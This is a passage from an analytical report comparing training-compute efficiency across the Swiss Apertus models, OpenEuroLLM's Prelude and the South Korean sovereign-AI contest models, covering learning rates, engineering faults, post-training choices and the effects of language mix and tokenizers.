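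In the test, the Swiss recipe was about 1.4 times as efficient as OLMo 2's at 7 billion parameters, but the finished Apertus 8B was 3.6 times less efficient than the finished OLMo 2 model on MMLU. The test stopped after 80 billion tokens, about half a per cent of a full Apertus run, and an early advantage may shrink later in training. The test also measured prediction error instead of exam scores. The two teams used different data for their finished models, and scores on knowledge tests depend heavily on training data.

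The replay may also help explain the low learning rate. With OLMo 2's settings, the loss of the 7-billion-parameter Apertus design spiked several times early on, and the team concluded that AdEMAMix would do better with a lower peak rate. The team had also halved the rate in earlier ablations without hurting performance. Both results would have been reasons to choose a low rate at 70 billion parameters, where a failed run would have been very expensive.

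### The Goldfish objective

One deliberate choice could have made Apertus less efficient for reasons unrelated to skill. To stop the models from reciting their training text word for word, the team used the Goldfish objective, which leaves about one token in 50 out of the loss:

loss = −(1 / number of kept tokens) × sum over the kept tokens of log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

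The model still reads the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but training never corrects its predictions of them. A fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones to omit, so a passage has the same gaps every time it appears. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess the missing token at each gap, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original wording.

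The team tested this by planting extracts from Project Gutenberg books in the training data, some of them 128 times. Given the start of a planted extract, Apertus reproduced no more of the rest than it did for extracts it had never seen. The method failed on famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which are all over the web with different line breaks. A different line break changes the calculation and moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what is left out of another. Of 10,672 extracts, the models closely reproduced 22.

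The direct loss from Goldfish is small. The computer processes all 15 trillion tokens, but the model learns to predict about 2 per cent fewer, or 14.7 trillion. The model could miss a fact that appears only once if its key word falls in a gap, but that should affect only about one such fact in 50. In the team's own trials, omitting 2 per cent of tokens did not lower benchmark scores. Apertus 8B used the same objective and nearly matched Llama, so Goldfish is unlikely to explain much of the larger model's shortfall.

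### Which faults a manual would have prevented

The engineering problems show know-how more directly than the scores do. The machine, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the team used 2,048 of them at first and later 4,096. Early in the run, speed varied a lot from hour to hour.

A good manual could have prevented some of the causes. Training data sat on slow storage until the team moved it to flash drives. The machines also kept small compiled programs in a shared folder, where they interfered with each other and sometimes crashed, so the team gave each machine its own copy in memory. Documentation would have identified a known bug in one software package but not solved it, because the fix was in a later version that did not yet work with the team's other software.

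In other areas the team did follow written methods. A large run on Alps failed every few hours, so the engineers had to decide how often to save a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work in each crash. They used the Young/Daly formula, which is standard in supercomputing:

time between saves ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

They settled on saving every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, so a crash would have lost about 12 minutes of training on average. Each job also queued the next one, and they kept spare machines ready to replace broken ones.

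The hardest problems came from new equipment, so no manual could have covered them. On the GH200, the main processor and the AI chip share a pool of memory, and the operating system sometimes took space that the AI chip needed. The engineers had to restrict many system processes and check that at least 90 per cent of the chip's memory was free before letting a machine join a job. A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, crashed whole machines until somebody patched it. The Nvidia driver fault mentioned earlier set off floods of interruptions on some processor cores. It was hard to trace because it slowed training only when the software was using those cores.

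The team credits industry partners with help on several of these problems, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from Nvidia and from HPE, which built the machine. As with the TEA laser, access to people who knew the equipment seems to have mattered. A national team without such contacts might have had much more trouble with the same chips. In the end, when the run used the full 4,096 chips, each kept 80 per cent of the speed it had in a run with 32.

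Almost none of this affects the compute factors, since idle chips perform no operations. The learning rate does affect them, but a manual would have been of limited use in choosing it. A manual could have included the advice to try several rates on small models and extrapolate, but the team already knew that and had run out of time.

Published accounts are also selective. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a manual based on training the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, warns that research reports show what worked and leave out the debugging. It describes how a subtle bug in splitting the model across chips damaged a training run. The manual came out in October 2025, a month after Apertus.

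A more complete record can be enough for an expert team. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained the Allen Institute's newer Olmo 3 7B from scratch. They worked from its published data, code and settings but used Google's own chips and software, and matched the original on text held back from training. This is strong evidence that a team can write down a training recipe well enough for others to follow, but weaker evidence that newcomers could follow it, because Google is one of the most experienced developers in the world. The Allen Institute's team also co-wrote the paper, so the engineers could ask the original developers for help, as the successful laser builders did.

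### A more conventional European run

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium funded partly by the European Union, took fewer technical risks than the Swiss team. It released its first official model in 2026. *Prelude 9B* describes a design that closely follows Alibaba's Qwen3. The consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, 80 per cent of them English, code and mathematics, using 1,024 chips on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer.

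The settings that OpenEuroLLM published are conventional too. The optimiser is Adam, which most developers use, with a peak learning rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, about three times Apertus 8B's. OpenEuroLLM planned to lower the rate over the last fifth of training, compared with the last tenth for the Swiss team. Prelude has 9.1 billion parameters, but 1.1 billion of them are used only to look up tokens. Without those, the parameter rule gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or two-thirds of the compute for Apertus 8B.

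The consortium says Prelude is consistently among the strongest open models it tested on multilingual benchmarks, and "broadly competitive" in English with fully open models of similar size. If Prelude matches Apertus 8B, it did so with a third less compute, but about a year later. If the compute needed to reach a given performance falls threefold each year, that would more than account for the saving, so the saving would not show that the consortium was more skilled.

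The consortium's announcement doesn't mention any problems during training, but a separate tour of the project gives them more emphasis. Thomas van Osch of SURF, the Dutch research computing organisation, leads the tour. OpenEuroLLM lists him as a task lead and "model babysitter". He promises to show who does the work and what happens when something breaks, and the tour has chapters on babysitting a run and on what to do when the loss starts rising. The babysitter role suggests that watching a large run still takes human judgement.

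OpenEuroLLM describes the training of its next model, which has 32 billion parameters, as "in its opening bars". This model will be a better test of experience than Prelude, since Apertus ran into trouble only at the larger size. The consortium also has a difficulty that the Swiss did not, because its grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours is spread over four supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), which do not all use the same chips. Engineers may have to solve some problems again on each machine.

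### What the run says about the team

Apertus 70B's low efficiency is weak evidence that the Swiss team lacked general skill. The team ran careful experiments, developed a recipe that beat two baselines on equal data, and kept 4,096 unfamiliar chips working. A single setting may account for most of the gap with Llama. The gap is also not large for a comparison of single models, since by the earlier estimate two equally skilled teams with one model each could differ by a factor of up to about 55.

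There is a stronger case that the team lacked know-how at this particular scale. This was its first model of this size, and it got much less from the extra compute than Meta, Alibaba or the Allen Institute did. But a shortage of time would have had the same effect. With a few more months, the same people could have tested several learning rates, and Meta had far more compute for such tests. The team also looked into mixture-of-experts designs but decided it had not tested them well enough to risk using them in the main run, which could also reflect either inexperience or a tight schedule.

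An experiment could settle part of the question. The checkpoints and code are public, so anyone with enough chips could restart Apertus 70B from the middle of the run with a higher learning rate. A trial of a trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifteenth of the original compute. If the scores rose sharply, the learning rate would be the likely cause; otherwise, the cause would more likely be the data or the design.

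Even a clear result would not show whether the missing knowledge was tacit. The Swiss team has written down its suspicion about the learning rate, so other teams can read it before they start. If newcomers who have read the Swiss account still use compute inefficiently on their first large models, despite having time to experiment, that would be better evidence for a skill that people must learn by doing.

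## Korean teams on one scoreboard

The Swiss team and its foreign competitors worked at different times, with different budgets and under different rules. A contest that the South Korean government started in 2025 removes many of these differences. Several Korean teams train large language models to the same deadlines, with state help with chips and data, and an outside company tests the models.

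### The contest

Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest as a tournament with a round about every six months. After each round, the government drops the weakest teams and moves their resources to the others. The government originally planned to have two winners by the end of 2026.

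For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and distributed them to LG, Upstage and NC AI. SK Telecom and Naver also competed, using their own chips. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the government's support as around 768 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for the second round and about 1,000 for the third. These figures are probably per team, since Upstage alone had 480 B200s in the first round.

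The government also spent about $45 million on data. Most of it went to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts, which all the teams shared. Each team received about $2 million more to buy its own data. The government offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

The contest holds the date, the country and roughly the scale of computing resources constant, which no comparison between Apertus and Llama can do. It is still far from a controlled experiment, because the teams chose their own model sizes, methods and English-language data.

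In January 2026, the government eliminated two teams, NC AI for coming last and Naver for using encoders from Alibaba's Qwen in its model. An encoder is a separate network that turns images or sound into a form the language model can use. According to Kan and colleagues, the government clarified its rules on foreign components only after the teams had submitted their models. Teams could copy a foreign design, but they had to train every component themselves from fresh weights. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the government did not reinstate it.

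Naver's case is weak evidence about its efficiency, because the encoders would hardly affect scores on text. The rule helps with measurement because it excludes weights that another developer used compute to train. But it did not stop LG and Upstage from reusing weights from their own earlier models, or SK Telecom and Upstage from training partly on text generated by other developers' models.

To fill the vacant place, the government held an extra selection and picked Motif Technologies, a start-up founded in February 2025.

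### Scores against compute

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to score the four second-round models on its Intelligence Index. The index combines nine tests covering scientific knowledge, programming, office work, using software tools and reading long documents. 서 (2026) reported the scores on August 13 in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*.

The training figures come from Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) and *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* model card. The table lists compute calculated by the parameter rule.

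| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 0.99 | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 250 billion | 15 billion | 11.9 trillion | 1.07 | 37 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.62 | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 750 billion | 37 billion | 11 trillion for its predecessor, plus further training | more than 1.52 | 31 |

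The figure for K-EXAONE 2.0 is a minimum because the model card omits the number of tokens used in part of its training. LG enlarged its first-round model, K-EXAONE, which had taken 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and then trained it further. Each trillion tokens of further training would add 0.22 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and half a trillion would be enough to put K-EXAONE 2.0 above A.X K2 in total compute.

The ranking of the four models by score is almost certainly the exact reverse of their ranking by compute. Motif 3 has the highest score and used the least compute, while K-EXAONE 2.0 probably has the lowest score and used the most.

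With only four models, an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in 24, so this doesn't mean that extra compute did harm. The differences in compute are also small. At the slope of 0.789 from the 809-model study, A.X K2's compute advantage of 1.6 times over Motif 3 should have given it a lead of about four points. Motif 3 led by 12, so something other than training compute must explain the result.

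The same slope suggests that Solar Open 2 is about 3.6 times less efficient than Motif 3, A.X K2 about 7 times and K-EXAONE 2.0 at least 11 times. These numbers are only illustrative because the slope comes from a different test, MMLU-Pro. They are also well within the 55-fold gap that could arise between single models from two equally skilled teams.

### Why the highest scorer went out

On August 18, five days after the scores appeared, the ministry eliminated Motif, even though the ministry itself had found that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China.

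The index counted for only 25 of the 100 marks. Tests by the National Information Society Agency, a Korean public body, counted for 15, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The ministry did not publish each team's marks, but it did give the gaps between the best and worst teams. These were 4 marks for all the benchmarks together, 2.4 for the expert reviews and 5 for the user evaluations (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*).

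Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index therefore counted for little. If the ministry simply scaled the index down to 25 marks, that lead became 4 marks, and Motif could have lost up to 7.4 marks in the other two parts.

The vice-minister responsible, Ryu Je-myung, said that Motif had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability. According to Lee, the ministry's praise for the three remaining teams included LG's risk management, SK Telecom's large commercial deployments, and Upstage's work with the web portal Daum and the Korean chip company FuriosaAI. A team can be strong in all of these without being good at turning compute into performance, so the index is a better guide to efficiency than the final result.

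LG's fall from first to last on benchmarks is partly due to a change in scoring. LG had the highest benchmark score in the first round, 33.6 out of 40. In the second round, the average was only 22.5, even though the ministry said Korean models had moved closer to the world's best. The second round must therefore have used harder tests or a stricter scale, and a team that did well on the old tests would not necessarily do well on the new ones.

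### Experience and skill

Motif's young age might suggest that experience hardly matters. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had each pre-trained language models before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The two that remained in the second round scored lowest on the index, and the two start-ups scored highest.

But a young company can employ experienced people. Motif was spun off from Moreh, a Korean company that makes software for AI computing, so its engineers probably knew a lot about running large clusters of chips. They had also trained an earlier model, Motif 2, and reused parts of its training system. This fits the case of the TEA laser, where the skill moved with people. Testing the idea would require the work histories of the engineers on each team. Upstage's second place might also be partly due to the recruitment subsidy, but $1.4 million would not pay for many senior researchers.

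The technical report contains better evidence of skill, because it describes several published methods that failed when the team first tried them. One was QK-Clip, a technique from the Chinese company Moonshot that stops certain values in the attention step from growing too large. It shrinks two sets of weights, the queries and the keys, by the same proportion. In Motif's design several sets of queries share one set of keys, and the repeated shrinking drove the keys towards zero. The engineers worked out why and gave the keys a smaller share of the reduction:

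share for the keys = 1 / (1 + √number of query sets that share them)

With four query sets, the keys take a third of the reduction instead of half.

Another problem was in the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that decides which groups of parameters, called experts, process each token. In the early layers, the router occasionally began sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. Motif Technologies overwrote each faulty router with a copy of the one in a neighbouring healthy layer and saw no further collapses.

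Diagnosing such faults under a deadline is a good example of the know-how the measure is supposed to detect. But the team then wrote down its solutions, including numerical warning signs. For example, if the least-used expert in a layer receives less than 30% as many tokens as the median expert, it is probably being starved. Other teams can now follow these rules without having had the same experience.

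The rivals' reports describe similar work. LG found that limiting certain values kept its deeper layers stable, and SK Telecom replaced its earlier method of stabilising training with a simpler one. These accounts show that all the teams had some of this skill, but not which team had the most.

Getting more computation out of each chip is also a skill, but the efficiency figures don't measure it. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 512 B200s for about 70 days. By the parameter rule, each chip averaged about 520 teraFLOP per second, or 12 per cent of the roughly 4,500 that Nvidia quotes for 8-bit arithmetic. The true share was probably nearer 16 per cent, because the chips recalculated many intermediate results to save memory. SK Telecom had collected 16.2 trillion tokens but had time to train on only about half that many. At twice the speed, it could have used nearly all of them. The model might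 then have been better, but not necessarily more compute-efficient.

### Pre-training or post-training

The index mostly tests finished models on practical tasks, so a high score may come from what a team did after pre-training. Motif's post-training closely matches the index's tests. The team trained seven specialist versions of the model, then used them as teachers for a single final model. The table pairs six of the nine tests with the most similar part of that training.

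| Test on the index | Subject | Similar training for Motif 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | Producing spreadsheets, slides and reports, which an AI judge compared with a reference |
| Terminal-Bench | Working in a computer terminal | Terminal tasks of up to 100 steps |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | Scientific computing problems, some of them parts of a larger problem |
| CritPt | Physics | Physical reasoning |
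| AA-Omniscience | Factual accuracy and invented answers | Hard questions with some credit for declining to answer |
| AA-LCR | Long documents | Finding and combining information in very long texts |

The training on factual questions shows how such a choice affects a score. Motif gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for declining and 0 for a wrong one. If partial answers are ignored, declining has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of a correct answer is below a third. Learning to decline in those cases would help on a test that penalises invented answers, even if the training added no factual knowledge.

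Such training is not cheating, since a model that has practised making spreadsheets may be more useful to an office worker as well as better at the test. The team also says it excluded tasks that overlapped with a well-known programming benchmark. But an industry source told 서 that a model tuned for particular tests may do less well in real use, and a ministry official said the evaluators were looking for such tuning. Motif's weaker usability result is consistent with over-tuning, but equally consistent with a small company having fewer customers and products than SK Telecom.

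Upstage used the same general method as Motif, with twelve specialists instead of seven, and scored ten points lower. The method alone therefore can't explain Motif's lead, though the choice of tasks might.

The amount of compute used for this stage probably doesn't explain it either. Each step of Motif's reinforcement learning used at most 1,152 attempts of up to 192,000 tokens each. If each of the six teachers trained this way had taken 1,000 steps at those limits, generating the text and learning from it would have taken about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 14 per cent of the compute for pre-training. The real figure was probably much lower. Motif did have one advantage. Its model uses 13.2 billion parameters per token and A.X K2 uses 33 billion, so Motif could train on two and a half times as many tokens with the same compute.

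Motif 3 also did well before any of this training. Its base model scored 68.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro, about 12 points above Zhang and colleagues' threshold for the top 2 per cent of open models at 10²⁴ FLOP. It also scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which has a similar number of active parameters. Motif warns that test procedures differ between developers, but a 12-point margin is large, so Motif 3's pre-training was evidently very efficient by international standards.

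The comparison with Switzerland is even more lopsided. Motif 3's base model scored 86.2 per cent on MMLU, while Apertus 70B scored 65.2 per cent with more than six times as much compute. If these scores are taken literally, the MMLU slope from the Swiss comparison implies that Motif 3 was about 400 times as efficient. Even the fastest published rate of progress, 60-fold a year, would explain only about a 30-fold difference over the ten months between the two releases.

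Engineering talent alone can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Much of it probably comes from resources that anyone could download. Public data from Nvidia made up about 70 per cent of Motif's training text, and many parts of its design came from papers by Chinese laboratories. SK Telecom also took much of its English web text from Nvidia, so Motif didn't have exclusive access, but it may have judged better how much of this material to use.

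The base scores do not show whether Motif's pre-training was better than its Korean rivals'. The simplest way to find out would be to run all four base models through the same knowledge tests. If Motif's lead disappeared in those tests, the lead must have come from post-training.

### LG's enlarged model

LG reused its older model through upcycling, in which a developer copies a trained model's weights into a larger network, adds new layers and experts, and continues training. *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) states that LG did this instead of starting from scratch. The model grew from 236 billion to 750 billion parameters. 정 (2026), in *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니*, describes upcycling as a way to increase the size quickly.

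The larger model scored about the same as the smaller one on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro (83.5 per cent, compared with 83.8) and lower on one mathematics contest (78.4, compared with 80.7). It did much better at practical programming, scoring 68.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software faults, compared with 49.4 for the smaller model.

LG AI Research reports results for both models on six of the nine tests in the index. The average rose from 37.7 to 42.0 per cent, and Terminal-Bench alone accounts for about half of the gain. LG's model improved between the rounds, but mainly on tasks where post-training makes a big difference.

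One likely reason is that the new parameters had too little training to become useful. Outsiders can't check this without a token count. Another possible reason is older data. LG lists its model's knowledge cutoff as the second quarter of 2025, compared with March 2026 for Motif 3.

Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said LG had to build a much larger model to compete with the world's leaders (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). He accepted that the improvement might look modest, but called it a necessary technical test and said that in the next round the team would use the know-how it had gained.

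If he is right, K-EXAONE 2.0's efficiency was low partly because the team was still learning. Livermore's early failures with new bomb designs were similar. A company has an obvious reason to describe a disappointing result this way, but the claim can be tested against the results of a later model.

### What changed between the rounds

Because three of the teams entered both rounds, their first and second models show how each changed in about half a year.

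| Team | First-round compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Second-round compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 1.98 | 1.62 | 18 per cent less |
| Upstage | 1.42 | 1.07 | 24 per cent less |
| LG | 1.52 | more than 1.52, including the first model | more |

SK Telecom got a better model from less compute. The company reports that A.X K2 beat its predecessor on every benchmark, by more than 30 percentage points on some. Press reports gave the average gain over 14 benchmarks as 32.2 percentage points, but this was probably a relative increase of 32.2%, since the company claims gains above 30 points only on some benchmarks.

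General progress explains only a small part of such gains. If the compute needed for a fixed score falls threefold to sixfold a year, SK Telecom's July budget, though smaller, was equivalent to 1.4 to 2 times its January budget. At a slope of 0.789, that would add three to six points to a mid-range score. SK Telecom also greatly increased the share of programming and tool-use examples in its data, which probably accounts for many of the larger gains.

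It is hard to say how much of the rest came from learning by doing. The company kept its tokeniser and most of its data-processing system, so experience with the first model must have helped. But it also had newer public data from Nvidia, stronger open models to write synthetic text, and new methods from other laboratories.

Even the learning rate, which may have caused the Swiss team's trouble, came largely from a published formula. For A.X K1, SK Telecom used:

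peak learning rate = 1.1576 × (training compute)^(−0.1529)

The formula gives 2.15 × 10⁻⁴ for the planned budget of 2.55 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the team chose 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. For A.X K2 it chose 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. SK Telecom could use the formula because, unlike the Swiss team, it trained with a standard optimiser. Teams that stay close to common practice can often use a codified method instead of the judgement that less conventional teams need.

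Upstage was already claiming high efficiency in the first round. It reported that Solar Open 1 matched the English scores of GLM-4.5-Base, a model from China's Zhipu, with 48 per cent as many tokens, and its Korean scores with 77 per cent as many. These token ratios equal compute ratios only if both models use the same number of parameters per token. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) attributes the efficiency to Upstage's synthetic data and to the order of easier and harder material in training.

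For Solar Open 2, Upstage changed the design and started from a small portion of the old model's weights. The new model replaces ordinary attention with linear attention in three of every four layers. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. Upstage tested the change on small models with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. The new design needed 210 billion tokens to reach 55 per cent on MMLU, compared with 671 billion for the old one. It also needed 210 billion to reach 63 per cent on HellaSwag, compared with 377 billion for the old one.

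This looks like a compute factor of 3.2 on one test and 1.8 on the other. The gain is smaller still when measured by prediction error. Using linear attention and dropping the usual signals for word position cut the tokens needed to reach a given error by about 17 per cent. Three other changes saved about 3, 1.5 and 1 per cent. All these changes together saved 22 per cent, or a factor of 1.3.

Upstage says that a small improvement in error can produce a large improvement in scores. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the saving in tokens differs between measures. If scores depended only on error, two models with the same error would have the same score, and the saving would be the same on every measure. The new design's advantage may grow during training, the design may help with test questions in a way that the error doesn't capture, or the difference may be due to chance. MMLU scores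 rise slowly in small models, so a small fluctuation can move the point at which a model reaches 55 per cent by many tokens.

Even the lowest of these factors is a real gain, but much of that gain came from published work. Moonshot had described the linear-attention layers, and other researchers had proposed the remaining changes. Upstage's contribution was to choose and combine them and check that they worked together. Another team could now copy the design from the report, but six months earlier it might not have known which papers to trust.

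Separating a team's own learning from progress that everyone shares requires comparing its improvement with other developers' over the same months. The third round, which the ministry planned for the second half of 2026, could allow this comparison among LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. If LG continued training its enlarged model and gained more from each unit of added compute than the other two, that would support Lim's claim that the second round was an investment.

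## How language mix changes the reading

The teams in the Korean contest all had to teach their models Korean, so the extra compute for a second language roughly cancels out in comparisons between them, but not in comparisons with a foreign model that learned mostly from English. A national team uses part of its compute on text that English benchmarks do not test, so it can look inefficient on them even if its engineers are just as skilled.

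### Tokens spent on other languages

This effect has a simple limit. Suppose the 40 per cent of Apertus's training text that was not in English did nothing for its English scores. Only 60 per cent of the compute would then have been useful, and Apertus would look 1.67 times less efficient than an equally good English-only model:

largest apparent shortfall = 1 / (1 − share of tokens in other languages)

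For Solar Open 2, Upstage kept the English share above 80 per cent, so the limit is 1.25.

The Swiss share fell from about 41 per cent at the start of training to about a third in the last 3 trillion tokens, judging by the dataset sizes that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list for each stage. The average for the 70B model is about 39 per cent, so the limit of 1.67 holds.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) puts the non-English share of Llama 3's training tokens at 8 per cent. The language mix can therefore account for at most a factor of 0.92 / 0.60, or 1.53, in Apertus's shortfall relative to Llama. That could explain all of the 8B model's 1.3-fold shortfall on MMLU, but it would leave a factor of at least 4.2 unexplained in the 70B model's 6.5-fold shortfall. With 1.53 times as much compute, the 70B model would have scored about 68 per cent instead of 65, while Llama scored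 76.

### When languages compete

Text in other languages can harm a model's performance, because all the languages share a limited number of parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. The limit doesn't account for this harm, because its worst case is that such text is useless.

Longpre and colleagues measured it with 774 training runs. In one experiment they trained a model on a single language, then trained another on an even mix of that language and a second one. They recorded how many tokens the mixed model needed to reach the same loss in the original language:

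transfer score = (2 × tokens for the single-language model − tokens for the mixed model) / tokens for the single-language model

A score of zero means that the mixed model needed twice as many tokens, so the second language neither helped nor harmed. The average was −0.23 for language pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. The researchers describe the scores as normalised, but if these averages are on the formula's scale, the mixed models needed 2.23 and 2.39 times as many tokens. In that case, each token in the second language cancelled about 0.10 or 0.16 of a token in the first. These penalties raise the limit for Apertus from 1.67 to about 1.8 or 1.9. The larger penalty raises the limit for Solar Open 2 from 1.25 to 1.3.

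These averages come from models with 2 billion parameters, and most of the individual scores are predictions from other experiments. Interference was weaker in larger models, so it is a poor explanation for Apertus 70B's shortfall against Llama, which was much bigger than the 8B model's.

Training on one language can also improve a model's performance in another. Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and English was among the five most helpful training languages for 19 of 30 languages. The benefit is often one-sided, though. English text may improve a Korean model's Korean a good deal, while Korean text does little for its English.

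To see how the two effects combine, Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to models trained on equal amounts of text in each of K languages:

loss = floor + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens per language. As languages are added, the first term after the floor grows because they share the same parameters, while the second shrinks because training on one language improves performance in others. By this formula, covering four times as many languages without losing performance in any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens. That is 3.8 times the compute, close to the fourfold increase expected if languages had no effect on each other. The token share is therefore a reasonable first estimate, at least when the languages get equal amounts of text.

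Apertus covers 1,811 languages, but the number may matter less than how much text each one gets. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) reports on 3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, 40 per cent of them English. The loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 other languages, as long as each language appeared in its natural proportion. When the researchers gave rare languages a larger share, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. Apertus used natural proportions, so its many languages probably did little harm to its English beyond the tokens they took up. All four researchers also worked on Apertus, so they had some stake in the result.

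With 25 languages, the two sampling methods gave almost the same English loss, but the average English benchmark score was 50 per cent with natural proportions and 43 per cent with boosted ones. The researchers attribute the higher score to related languages such as German and French, which get more text under natural proportions. It is unclear why this extra text would raise the benchmark score without lowering the loss.

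Interference between languages also depends on the model's architecture. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the same number of active parameters and the same amount of text per language. Going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss on the original 12, but with 32 experts the increase was 83 per cent smaller than in a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. The main experiments went up to only 590 million active parameters, but the results suggest that interference is a smaller problem for the Korean mixture-of-experts models than for Apertus, which is dense.

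### How much text a token holds

Equal token counts do not mean equal amounts of text. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and one built mainly from English will cut Korean words into many small pieces. Upstage reports that the tokenizers of leading foreign models need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as its own for the same Korean text. On general Korean text, its tokens hold 5.40 bytes on average, compared with 4.36 for Qwen3.5, the best of the foreign models. (A Korean syllable usually takes three bytes.)

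Under the parameter rule, a team with a worse tokenizer uses more compute to train on the same text. In an earlier test on Korean chat answers, Upstage measured 4.69 bytes per token for its own tokenizer and 3.19 for DeepSeek V3's. At those rates, a trillion tokens of text under Upstage's tokenizer would be nearly 1.5 trillion under DeepSeek's, so training on the same text would take nearly 1.5 times as much compute.

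The effect on a model's total compute is much smaller. At most a fifth of Solar Open 2's text is not English, so even a tokenizer that needed 1.9 times as many tokens for that text would have added only 18 per cent to the total. The Korean teams' tokenizers are also similar in efficiency. On prompts for Korean office tasks, Upstage's averaged 4.41 bytes per token, A.X K1's 4.27 and K-EXAONE's 4.12.

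A good tokenizer improves efficiency but does not require much tacit skill. Upstage built a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens from text that was 22 per cent Korean, and published both figures. The Swiss team compared four tokenizers on 55 languages and adapted the one from the French company Mistral because its token counts were the most even across languages. A large vocabulary does add computation, since every token, including English ones, has to pass through a larger output layer. In Solar Open 2 that layer makes up about 5 per cent of the active parameters.

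### Turning the test around

If English tests put a multilingual model at a disadvantage, tests in other languages should favour it. The table adds INCLUDE to the earlier comparisons with Llama 3.1, with scores again converted into compute using the slope between Llama's two sizes.

| Test | Apertus 8B against Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 70B against Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 1.3 times less efficient | 6.5 times less efficient |
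| Global-MMLU (multilingual version) | 1.5 times more efficient | 4 times less efficient |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in 44 languages) | 2.4 times more efficient | 2.6 times less efficient |

The smaller model is well ahead on INCLUDE, but the larger one is still behind. This is further evidence that something other than language held the larger model back.

Apertus was trained on about five times as much non-English text as Llama for the same compute. If a model's ability in each language came only from text in that language, moving from an English test to a non-English one should have improved Apertus's relative efficiency by a factor of nearly 8. From MMLU (English) to INCLUDE (non-English), it improved by a factor of about 3 for the small model and 2.5 for the large one. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that training on English text also improved Llama's performance in other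 languages.

The Korean results are closer. On nine Korean tests that Upstage ran, Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 84.9. Without the three tests that Upstage wrote itself, the averages are 83.9 and 83.6, so the two models are practically level in Korean either way. On 15 English tests scored out of 100, DeepSeek led by 64.0 to 62.4. The choice of language can therefore change which model looks more efficient.

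The choice of Korean test can matter more than the choice of language. Upstage's first-round model, Solar Open 1, beat Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 by 25 points on CLIcK and 35 on HAE-RAE, both tests of Korean language and culture. It lost on the other seven tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. A Korean benchmark may test knowledge of Korea or general ability in Korean, and a national model can be strong in one and weak in the other.

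The right score to use depends on the question. Someone forecasting how quickly advanced AI will spread should care most about abilities such as programming and mathematics, which are much the same in any language. A judgement of a team's skill is fairer if it includes the languages the team set out to serve, since a team that used 40 per cent of its tokens on them did not waste that compute. But a good home-language score may also reflect access to data that foreign rivals lack, such as the Korean books and broadcasts that the government bought for the contest.

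### Translated tests and local ones

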